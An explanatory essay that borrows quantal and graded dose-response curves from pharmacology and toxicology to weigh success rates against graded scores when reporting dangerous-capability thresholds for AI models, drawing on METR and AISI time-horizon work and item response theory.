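# Success rate or graded score: reporting dose-response thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities

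## What quantal and graded dose-response curves measure

A dose-response curve shows how subjects' response changes with the dose they receive. The horizontal axis shows the dose, such as milligrams of a drug or the concentration of an insecticide. The vertical axis shows the response, which pharmacologists measure in two ways. A graded response has a size, such as the number of points by which a patient's blood pressure falls. A quantal response, such as death or a seizure, either occurs or doesn't, and experimenters report the fraction of subjects in which it occurs. Both methods tend to produce an S-shaped curve that rises from a floor to a ceiling, and the two curves can look identical.

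Tests of dangerous AI capabilities involve the same choice. AI developers and government institutes run these tests to find out whether a model could, for example, carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon. Typically the testers give the model several trials at a task, each with a fixed token budget (the amount of text it may read and produce). They can then report a success rate, which is the share of trials that reached an agreed point, or a graded score for how far the model got, such as the mean number of steps it completed. A developer that has promised extra safeguards once a model crosses a threshold has to decide which of these numbers the threshold refers to.

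### The graded curve

A graded curve describes one subject, one piece of tissue, or an average over several. Its usual formula is the Hill equation:

E = E0 + (Emax − E0) × d^n / (EC50^n + d^n)

Here d is the dose and E is the effect at that dose. E0 is the effect with no drug, and Emax is the effect the curve approaches at very high doses. EC50, short for "half maximal effective concentration", is the dose that takes the effect halfway from E0 to Emax. The exponent n, the Hill coefficient, sets the steepness. When d equals EC50, the fraction on the right is one half for any n, so changing n doesn't move the curve's midpoint.

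Suppose a drug raises a patient's heart rate from 60 beats a minute towards a maximum of 100, with an EC50 of 10 mg and n = 1. The heart rate is 80 at 10 mg, 90 at 30 mg and only 96 at 90 mg. With n = 3, a third of the EC50 would barely raise the heart rate, to about 61, but 30 mg would raise it to almost 99.

*Dose-Effect Relationship*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Eau Claire, derives the n = 1 case of the equation from the binding of drug molecules to receptors, assuming that the effect is proportional to the share of receptors occupied. This curve is gradual because going from 10% to 90% of the maximal response takes 81 times as much drug, according to GraphPad, a maker of statistical software. For other values of n the factor is 81^(1/n), so 9 for n = 2 and 3 for n = 4. An AI model has no receptors, so a Hill curve fitted to its results is a convenient shape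 that doesn't represent a mechanism, and its parameters are only as reliable as the fit.

So n expresses how sensitive one subject's response is to a change in dose. (Pharmacologists also use "sensitivity" for the position of the curve: *Differential tissue response to growth hormone in mice*, for instance, takes the EC50 as its measure of sensitivity and the top of the curve as its measure of responsiveness.)

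An EC50 is ambiguous unless the experimenter states what counts as 0% and what counts as 100%, as GraphPad's *50% of what?* explains. Emax is where the tested subject's curve levels off, which may be well below the largest possible effect. If an AI model starts at zero and levels off at 12 steps of a 20-step task, however large its token budget, its EC50 is the budget at which it completes 6 steps. A low EC50 would make the model look potent, even though it does not finish the task at any budget.

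### The quantal curve

In the 1920s toxicologists commonly expressed the strength of a poison as its "minimal lethal dose". Trevan (1927), in *The Error of Determination of Toxicity*, argued that the phrase had no fixed meaning, because different authors used it for the dose that killed an occasional animal, half of the animals, or all of them. For cocaine in mice, the dose that was certain to kill was 3.85 times the dose that killed only an occasional animal, and for dysentery toxin the factor was about 20.

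The explanation is that the smallest fatal dose, which later writers call the tolerance, varies from animal to animal. Trevan pooled the results for several hundred mice injected with cocaine, drew a smooth curve through the death rates, and took differences along that curve to estimate how many mice had a tolerance within each dose interval. The middle column below shows those estimates, and the right-hand column shows their running total.

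| Dose (mg per 20 g of mouse) | Mice whose own lethal dose lies in this interval | Mice killed by the dose at its upper end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2–0.3 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 15% | 16% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 38% | 54% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 25% | 79% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 11% | 90% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 6.5% | 96.5% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 2.5% | 99% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 1% | 100% |

The running total is what an experimenter sees. A dose of 0.5 mg kills the 38% of mice whose lethal dose lies between 0.4 and 0.5 mg, but it also kills the 16% that a smaller dose would have killed. The middle column rises to a hump and falls away again, so the total grows slowly at first, quickly around 0.45 mg, and slowly again once only the hardiest mice are left. That is the S-shape. In the notation of Finney (1952), in *Probit Analysis*, the standard textbook on the method for decades, the fraction P that responds to a dose d is the area under the tolerance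 distribution f up to that dose:

P(d) = ∫ f(t) dt, taken from t = 0 to t = d

So the steepness of the quantal curve at any dose equals the height of the hump at that dose. If all the mice had the same tolerance, the curve would be a vertical step.

Trevan proposed replacing the minimal lethal dose with the median lethal dose (LD50), the dose that kills half of a large group. For cocaine it was 0.490 mg. The ED50 is the equivalent for any all-or-none response. The median was appealing partly because an experimenter can find it by testing a few doses on either side, without mapping the whole curve. Trevan also acknowledged that small groups give noisy results. If 30 mice each receive exactly the median dose, chance can plausibly explain anywhere from about 7 to about 23 deaths.

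The cocaine distribution has a longer tail on the side of the high doses, and this turned out to be common. Bliss (1935), in *The Calculation of the Dosage-Mortality Curve*, reported that tolerances usually follow a symmetrical bell curve once the dose is on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling counts as an equal step. Gaddum (1933), in *Methods of biological assay depending on a quantal response*, had converted the death rate into standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve and called the result the "normal equivalent deviation". If 20 beetles out of 40 die, the deviation is 0, and if 38 out of 40 die, it is 1.645. Bliss added 5 to avoid negative numbers, and in 1934 named the result the probit. In most of the cases that Bliss and others had tried, probits fell on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the dose. The slope of the line is one divided by the standard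 deviation of the log tolerances, so a steep line means that the beetles have similar tolerances.

### Two midpoints and two slopes

The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), in its entry *dose-response and dose-effect relationships*, reserves "dose-response" for the proportion of individuals that show an all-or-none effect and "dose-effect" for the magnitude of a change in an individual. Few people outside toxicology keep to this distinction, and the names of the midpoints are even less consistent. Writers use "EC50" both for the dose that gives half of the maximal effect and for the dose at which half of a population responds. "ED50" is also ambiguous. *ED50*, in the medical reference work StatPearls, defines it by 50% of the population, the University of Edinburgh's *Glossary terms* by 50% of the maximum response, and IUPAC's *median effective dose, ED50* by either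 one. From here on, "graded EC50" means the dose for half of the maximal response, and "ED50" means the dose at which half of the subjects or half of the trials show the all-or-none response.

The slopes are easier to confuse, because the same formula fits both curves. If the tolerances follow a particular bell-like distribution (the log-logistic, which is hard to tell from Bliss's), the quantal curve is

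P(d) = d^n / (ED50^n + d^n)

and that is the Hill equation with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. The log-logistic family is by far the most used in dose-response work, according to Ritz, Baty and colleagues (2015), in *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*. Their software fits it to both sorts of data and changes only the assumption about random scatter: usually a normal distribution for measurements and a binomial one for counts of successes.

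In the graded curve, n was the sensitivity of one subject's response to the dose, but in the quantal curve it measures how closely the subjects resemble one another. The standard deviation of the natural logarithm of tolerance is about 1.8 divided by n. Lutz, Lutz and Andersen describe the quantal curve in terms of recruitment, with only the susceptible individuals affected at low doses and the more resistant ones joining them as the dose rises. The fraction of patients whom an inhaled anaesthetic immobilises, for example, climbs very steeply with concentration. *Relevant Concentrations of Inhaled Anesthetics* concludes that the steepness comes from the limited variation between individuals. It therefore need not reflect a steep molecular mechanism, such as many receptors acting together.

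### Turning one into the other with a cut-off

Any graded response becomes quantal once somebody chooses a cut-off, the minimum result that counts as a success. The textbook of Pharmacology Canada uses the example of glimepiride, a diabetes drug that lowers blood glucose. The amount by which each patient's glucose falls is a graded response. If a fall of at least 1 mmol/L counts as a positive response, each patient either responds or does not, and the clinic can plot the percentage of responders against the dose. The ED50 is the dose at which half of the patients have a fall of at least that size. A patient whose glucose fell by 0.9 mmol/L is in the same category as one whose glucose did not change, and nobody can recover the difference from the percentages.

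Chiu and Slob (2015), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*, work out how the midpoints relate. Their example uses haematocrit, the proportion of blood volume made up of red cells. If animals count as responders when their haematocrit has changed by at least 5%, the ED50 of the quantal curve is the dose at which the average animal shows a 5% change. The quantal midpoint therefore depends on the cut-off and can be far from the graded EC50.

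The Hill equation shows how far apart they can be. Suppose every subject has a curve that starts at zero, with the same maximum and the same n, and that subjects differ only in their EC50. Let the cut-off be a fraction f of the maximum. Solving for the dose at which a subject just reaches it gives

tolerance = EC50 × (f / (1 − f))^(1/n)

Suppose five subjects have EC50s of 5, 8, 10, 13 and 20 mg, and n = 1. If the cut-off is half of the maximum, the bracket equals 1, so each subject's tolerance is its EC50 and the group's ED50 is the median, 10 mg. Raising the cut-off to 90% of the maximum multiplies every tolerance by nine, which raises the ED50 to 90 mg even though no subject responds differently.

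The formula also shows that the two slopes are independent in this case. Changing the cut-off or the shared n multiplies all five tolerances by the same factor, so the least susceptible subject still needs four times the dose of the most susceptible one. On a logarithmic dose scale, the quantal curve shifts sideways but keeps the same slope.

This is why Chiu and Slob insist that a limit on exposure needs two numbers, a magnitude and an incidence, as in "the dose at which 1% of the population loses more than 10% of its body weight". Toxicologists also choose a magnitude in advance for graded data when they estimate a benchmark dose, the dose that produces a small change of that size. Chiu and Slob note, however, that some effects, such as malformations and tumours, may have no underlying degree. The observed percentage might then be each animal's own probability of being affected at that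 dose. Finney's rule of thumb was to measure a quantity wherever one is available and to keep quantal methods for responses that cannot be graded, such as death.

### Subject, dose and response in an AI test

Searches turned up no published work that applies the quantal-graded distinction by name to tests of dangerous AI capabilities, so the positions below come from reporting practice and statistics. The closest work, *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), models such tests mathematically. Its "test sensitivity" function gives the rate at which testers detect that a system can reach a given level of danger.

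The mathematics of dose-response curves does not require a living subject or a chemical dose, which makes it less odd to apply them to AI. Finney's list of possible stimuli includes "a mental test". *A comparison of tolerance distributions in bioassay* extends the method to explosives, where the dose is the height of a drop and each charge has a height above which it detonates.

In most AI tests, the nearest thing to a subject is one trial. The analogy is weakest here, because a laboratory has many different mice, while the tester usually runs one model repeatedly, and the runs differ largely because the model picks its words partly at random. Physiologists have, however, fitted quantal curves to repeated trials of one individual. In *Behavioral paradigm for the evaluation of stimulation-evoked somatosensory perception thresholds in rats*, each rat had to react whenever it noticed a stimulus,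 which was a sound for one group and an electrical pulse for another. The researchers plotted the percentage of hits against stimulus strength and read off a separate ED50 for each rat. Each ED50 describes one rat's reliability, so it doesn't show how rats differ. A single model's success rate likewise describes only that model's reliability. Uplift trials do have a population of subjects, because they compare people who have access to a model with people who do not.

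The dose is whatever the tester varies along the horizontal axis. A token budget behaves much like a drug, in that a larger one generally allows more progress, and so does the number of attempts. Task length works in reverse. The longer the task, the less often the model succeeds, so the curve falls from left to right. The formula copes with this, and Ritz and colleagues note that many of the standard functions fit falling curves as well as rising ones. For a task that takes a skilled person a time L,

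P(L) = 1 / (1 + (L / L50)^n)

where L50 is the length at which half of the trials succeed. With L50 at one hour and n = 1, the model succeeds on 80% of trials at 15-minute tasks and on 20% at four-hour tasks. (L50 is what AI researchers call a 50% time horizon.) Replace L with its inverse, 1/L, and the ordinary rising curve comes back, with ease of the task as the dose. Tolerance turns round as well, and becomes the longest task that a given trial would still have completed.

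A midpoint is useless without a named axis because the possible doses are so different. "50% success at two million tokens" comes from varying the effort on a fixed task, while "50% success at one hour" comes from varying the task, ideally with the effort held fixed. The two results cannot go on the same graph because their doses measure different things.

A graded response is a count or a score, such as the number of steps completed, points on a marking scheme, or the share of a system that the model got into. A quantal response is whether the trial reached a cut-off. Testers often put the cut-off at the end of the task, where it hardly looks like a choice, but they could also calculate a success rate for any earlier point.

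### An invented example with 20 steps

In a hypothetical test, two models each get ten trials at a task of 20 steps in a fixed order, such as a simulated break-in to a company network. Every trial has the same token budget, so the dose is constant and the results give one point on each model's curve. Model A's trials end after 20, 20, 20, 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 9 and 7 steps. Model B's trials all end after 13 steps. Both models average 13 steps, so a report that gave only the mean graded score would show no difference between them.

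| Cut-off (steps) | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| 10 | 8/10 | 10/10 |
| 12 | 4/10 | 10/10 |
| 13 | 3/10 | 10/10 |
| 14 | 3/10 | 0/10 |
| 20 | 3/10 | 0/10 |

With the cut-off at the full 20 steps, A succeeds in three trials out of ten and B in none. Moving the cut-off to 10 steps reverses the order, with B succeeding in every trial and A in eight out of ten. Which cut-off matters depends on where the harm occurs. If an attacker gains nothing before step 20, only A has done anything dangerous, and it did so in three trials. But if step 10 already exposes customers' passwords, B causes that harm more reliably. A's mean of 13 steps does not match the result of any of its trials.

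A model's mean number of steps equals the sum of its success rates at every cut-off from 1 to 20. B has a success rate of 100% at thirteen cut-offs and zero at seven, which adds up to 13. A has 100% at seven, 90% at two, 80%, 60% and 40% at one each, and 30% at eight, which also adds up to 13. Because the mean gives each step the same weight, a tester who reports it is in effect treating the move from step 3 to step 4 as just as important as the move from step 19 to step 20.

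## The case for reporting a success rate per trial

The argument for a success rate is that many of the outcomes people fear from AI are like step 20 of the invented test, because only the last step does the harm. An attacker who gets through 15 of the 20 steps needed to steal a company's data has not stolen three quarters of the data. Finney's advice to measure a quantity wherever one is available does not necessarily favour counting steps, because the steps measure how far the attempt got, while the harm itself may have no intermediate sizes, just as a mouse is either dead or alive.

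A success rate is also easy to understand. "Three of the ten attempts succeeded" needs no marking scheme, whereas a score of 65 out of 100 means little to a reader who doesn't know how the testers awarded the marks.

The strongest consideration is probably that a success rate is a probability, so it can go straight into an estimate of risk:

expected successes per year = attempts per year × success rate per attempt

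If 200 criminals a year each use a model to attempt one attack, a 2% success rate gives an estimate of four successful attacks a year. A mean score of 13 steps can't be used in this calculation without knowing how often a model with that mean finishes the task. Using the success rate this way assumes that real attempts resemble the trials, so 2% is too high if real targets have defenders and the test network had none.

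### Success rates across levels of difficulty

A success rate on one task describes only that task, so testers need tasks of varying difficulty to describe a model more generally. The AI security company Irregular sets out a simple way to use them in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*. The company sorts tasks into difficulty levels, runs each task several times, and plots the percentage of successful attempts at each level. The curve usually starts near 100%, falls across the middle levels, and ends near zero. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate the testers chose beforehand, such as 10%.

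Suppose a model succeeds in 100%, 95%, 60%, 15% and 0% of attempts at levels 1 to 5. Its capability level lies between 4 and 5 if the threshold is 10%, but between 3 and 4 if the threshold is 50%. Irregular accepts that a single number loses information, but defends using one by arguing that decision-makers often need it.

The risk assessment then compares the capability level with a required minimum and does not treat it as a probability. An attacker can usually carry out a given threat through several combinations of skills, each with its own minimum levels. A model poses the risk if it meets all the minimums of any one combination. For example, skill at writing deceptive emails is irrelevant by itself to autonomous attacks on large corporate networks, but it matters much more in a model that can also exploit software flaws and move between machines.

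Difficulty levels are only ranks, however. Which tasks count as level 4 depends on who sorted them, so nobody can compare level 4 in one company's test with level 4 in another's.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, replaces the levels with the time a skilled person needs for the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. METR timed experienced professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. (If two people need one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.) Researchers estimated the length of the other tasks. METR then ran about eight trials of each model on each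 task.

The method becomes quantal at the next step, when METR converts continuous scores to a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only right and wrong answers, but others produce a continuous score, such as the speed of a program. For each of these, METR uses a cut-off that represents human performance. In HCAST, which supplies most of the tasks longer than a minute, the cut-off is the target score that the human participants were trying to reach. In RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour research problems in machine learning, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. One long task is to make a trading simulator run 30 times as fast. If the cut-off is 30, a trial that makes it 29 times as fast counts as a fail, the same as one that doesn't speed it up at all.

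Kwa and colleagues also tried leaving the scores continuous. This gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of nearly two hours, about the same as o3's under pass/fail scoring, even though o3 did far better on the RE-Bench problems. They thought continuous scoring captured more information from the eight-hour tasks but overstated the horizons of recent models. Averaging half marks on a task is easier than matching a human in half of the trials.

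METR then fits a logistic curve to the passes and fails, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis. This is the falling curve from the previous section, with METR's h in place of L50 and b in place of n:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task. For each model, METR's software finds the h and b that make the observed passes and fails most probable. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so each task in a family of four counts half as much as a task with no similar tasks in the set. The fitted h is the model's 50% time horizon, which is an ED50 measured in task length.

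The same fit gives a horizon for any other success rate p. Setting P(t) equal to p and solving for t gives the formula in a research note from METR:

horizon_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

For a model with h = 4 hours and b = 0.8, the bracket at p = 80% is 1/p − 1 = 0.25 and the exponent is 1/b = 1.25. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.25^1.25 × 240 minutes, or about 42 minutes. The 95% horizon is 6 minutes and the 99% horizon is 46 seconds. This slope is realistic for models of early 2025, though the four-hour horizon is not. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b between roughly 0.8 and 1.

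### Why 50%, and the latest figures

The slope b affects every horizon except the 50% one, because the bracket in the formula equals 1 at p = 50%. If b were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the model's 50% horizon would still be four hours, but its 80% horizon would fall from 42 minutes to 24, and its 99% horizon from 46 seconds to 7.

METR's reasons for reporting a 50% horizon are mostly about how many tasks it has. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. One of the original paper's main authors wrote in a post for METR that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost no errors among them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. METR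 expects to lose little by staying at 50%, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same pace, doubling every 207 and 204 days respectively in the original data. Trevan's case for the median lethal dose was also partly practical.

In the same post, METR notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, so the choice of 50% does not mean that succeeding half the time is good enough.

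In the original paper, o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. By early 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

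METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR has added much longer tasks, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

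The estimated speed of the trend depends partly on which tasks METR includes. When METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026). METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

### AISI's cyber time horizon

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same method to cybersecurity but reads the curve at an 80% success rate. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest. Each trial has a budget of 2.5 million tokens.

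AISI estimates that, with that token budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the test. This estimate includes the dose, the success rate and the token budget, and most capability reports would be clearer if they included all three.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or a little under threefold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, and AISI could not yet tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

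The budget of 2.5 million tokens is low compared with the 100 million AISI has used in some other tests. AISI keeps the cap because without it the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The fit needs tasks on which the model often fails to place the 80% point. If every trial succeeds, a larger h always fits slightly better because it brings the curve closer to 100% at every task, so no finite h fits best.

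The cap therefore keeps the horizon measurable and lets AISI compare models under the same conditions, but the horizon understates what an attacker with a larger budget could do. AISI also finds that newer models gain the most from extra tokens, so the understatement may be growing, and the true trend could be steeper than the published one.

### Few trials and no successes

Trials are expensive, so testers usually run only a few. GPT-5.5, for example, completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks in 3 of 10 attempts. The standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the underlying success rate. The probability of three or more successes in ten is about 2.5% if the true rate is 7%, and the probability of three or fewer is about the same if the true rate is 65%. A risk estimate that multiplies by the success rate would be almost ten times higher at the top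 of this interval than at the bottom.

Running more trials narrows the interval. With 30 successes in 100 trials, it is about 21% to 40%. A time horizon gets some of this benefit by pooling trials across tasks. METR's curve for one model uses more than a thousand trials from its whole task collection.

Repeating one task a hundred times is a poor substitute for testing a hundred tasks, because trials of the same task tend to have the same result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 83% of the sets of repeated trials in METR's data were all passes or all fails. This is why METR's intervals account for the choice of tasks as well as chance within a task, and why they are so wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

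A model that fails all ten trials of a task could still have a true success rate as high as about 26%, at the usual one-sided 95% confidence, but readers can easily take 0 out of 10 to mean that the model can't do the task. If the true success rate is p, the probability of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5% when p is about 26%. If 200 people a year each made one attempt, a 26% success rate would mean about 52 successes. To show that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence, a tester would need 299 failures in a row.

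A tester who reports success rates can deal with this by publishing the upper bound alongside the zero, and by choosing the number of trials to match the success rate that would be worrying. Results on easier tasks also help. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 30 minutes and b = 0.8. The fitted curve gives it a success rate of about 10% on eight-hour tasks, so ten trials of such a task would all fail more than a third of the time. The shorter tasks therefore provide information about the eight-hour task that ten trials of it would probably not reveal. This assumes that one smooth curve fits both, and a dangerous task may contain an obstacle that none of the shorter tasks has.

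### Models that pass almost everything

A model's ED50 can't be measured if it passes every task, which is why AISI imposed its cap. The cap has only postponed the problem. AISI's collection has just six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Even with 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview passed all six in every trial, and GPT-5.5 passed five of them in every trial. AISI can infer only that both models' horizons are long.

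The estimates become unreliable well before a model reaches that point. METR's research note shows this by counting every Claude Opus 4.6 trial on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The altered model is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubles, to over two hours.

The logistic curve explains this odd result. It approaches 100% at very short tasks, and a failure where the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success adds ten times as large a penalty to the fit as a failure at 50%. The software reduces the penalty by making the whole curve shallower. A shallower curve falls below 80% at a shorter task length but reaches 50% at a longer one, and the data include few long tasks to correct it. Without the failures at short tasks, the curve can be steeper.

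METR tried several other curves, including one that never rises above 99.5%. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The choice of tasks mattered at least as much. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from about 12 hours to just over 7.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, and METR's November update includes some, but they are expensive to build and time. Graded scores have a ceiling too, since a model that completes all 20 steps of a task cannot score any higher. Ceilings are therefore a reason to find harder tests, but not a reason to prefer graded scores.

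### Human time as a scale of difficulty

METR has to estimate its dose, the length of a task, from the varying times of a few people, whereas a pharmacologist can weigh a dose. According to the research note, 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Such errors probably make the longest horizons too long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

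A more basic objection is that human time may be the wrong scale even when the timing is accurate. METR's curve treats equal ratios of time as equal steps in difficulty, so going from 3 minutes to 30 counts the same as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. In place of the logarithm of human time, they put a function f that can bend:

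log(P / (1 − P)) = a − b × f(log t)

Each model has its own ability a, but all the models share b and f. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and it never falls as human time increases. If METR's assumption were right, f would be a straight line.

The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore requires much less improvement from an AI model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian fitted two versions of their statistical model, and both predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's approach did on all 12 of their measures. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons between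 2 and 15 minutes, so the correction matters less for the newest ones. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could also have flat or steep regions at longer task lengths.

They also noticed that the abilities a, once rescaled, almost match the horizons from METR's straight-line model, while their own corrected horizons match METR's less closely. So METR's chart may be a good record of ability with a misleading unit on its axis.

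This objection weakens claims about the size of an improvement, such as "the horizon has tripled", much more than it weakens a success rate itself. If a model passes half of the trials at 15-minute tasks, that remains true however hard those tasks are for AI. A graded score would face the same objection. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals the way a thermometer does, and a count of completed steps would need the same defence as a count of minutes.

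A developer that writes a horizon into a safety threshold has to account for the flat region. A model with a 4-minute horizon needs only a small improvement to reach a threshold of 15 minutes, even though that is almost four times as long.

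## The case for reporting a graded capability score

Suppose two models each fail all ten trials of a 20-step network attack. One model's trials end between steps 2 and 5, while the other's end at step 18 or 19. Both have a success rate of 0 out of 10, with the same upper bound of 26%, so a tester who reports only success rates describes them identically. A tester who also reports the step counts can show the difference without running more trials.

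Most trials on a hard test fail, so most of the evidence about an agent's capability is in the failed trials. That is why *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a test of computer use built by the XLANG Lab and collaborators, gives partial credit. The original OSWorld recorded only passes and failures, so an agent that did nothing useful got the same zero as one that finished nearly everything but missed a last check. A model's total score on a set of problems can hide differences in the same way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was substantially more capable.

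A graded score also removes the need to choose a single cut-off. In the invented ten-trial example, moving the cut-off from 20 steps to 10 reversed the order of the two models. A tester who picks the cut-off after seeing the results can also exaggerate a difference. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) warns medical researchers against the "optimal" cut-off, the one that gives the most convincing result. Using it makes groups look more different than they are and the confidence interval too narrow.

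A safety threshold requires a yes-or-no decision, but the data used to make that decision don't have to be yes or no as well. Erik (2026), in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, attacks the practice of reducing data to two categories in clinical research, and a commenter there gives the example of a track coach. The coach either sends a runner to the Olympics or doesn't, but still records each runner's time rather than just "fast" or "slow".

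Developers also want to know how close a model is to a threshold it hasn't reached. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan to match each capability threshold to a measurable test score, and to prepare safeguards according to forecasts of when models will reach that threshold. If three successive models all have a success rate of 0%, a forecaster has no trend to extrapolate. Mean scores of 4, 8 and 11 steps would show one, although a model can improve on the early steps and remain stuck on the last.

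### What testers grade

The simplest graded score counts the milestones a model reaches. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 ordinary office and professional tasks, such as filing an expense claim across several websites, with an average of 27 checkpoints each. The scoring program compares the final state of the computer with all the checkpoints and doesn't require the model to reach them in a fixed order, because there may be several valid routes to the goal. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model tested, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. A tester can count milestones in a simulated cyberattack in the same way.

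Some work has no natural steps, so testers mark it against a rubric. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, includes a test in which models write biology laboratory protocols. An AI judge marks each protocol out of 10 for feasibility. The scale has a meaningful cut-off at 5, because a protocol that scores lower lacks at least one essential component and would not work. AISI also checked the rubric against laboratory work with some of the protocols.

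AISI reports other results relative to human experts. Biologists with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on its open-ended biology questions, and by 2025 the best models were 60% above that baseline, a score of about 61%. The baseline gives readers a reference point, but the percentages are awkward to compare between subjects. Chemists scored 48% on the chemistry questions, so a perfect score would be 108% above the expert baseline in chemistry and 163% above it in biology.

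### Ability as a graded score

Raw scores from different tests are hard to combine, because 60% on an easy test may show less ability than 20% on a hard one. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, deals with this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use its two-parameter model, in which the probability of a correct answer is

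P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly half the time, and a model one unit above it does so 73% of the time. This is the log-logistic quantal curve again, with ability in place of the logarithm of the dose, b in place of the logarithm of the ED50, and a in place of n.

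An ability estimate is a graded score that testers can calculate from passes and fails alone, if they have enough questions of varying difficulty. It differs from the percentage of correct answers because questions with high discrimination count for more, so two models that each answer 40 questions correctly can have different ability estimates. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, warns that readers will misinterpret results if evaluators don't state which of these two measures they are reporting.

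A question provides the most information about a model's ability when the model has an even chance of passing it. The information is a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of passing and a is how sharply the question discriminates between ability levels. A question that the model passes 5% of the time therefore provides only 19% as much information as an equally discriminating question that it passes half of the time. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this formula to choose questions for each model as the test went on, and about ten questions were enough to recover the full score on several safety benchmarks.

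In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to dangerous knowledge. They gave 12 commercial models multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry and biology and estimated each model's ability with a standard error. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly combines results from several mathematics tests, question by question.

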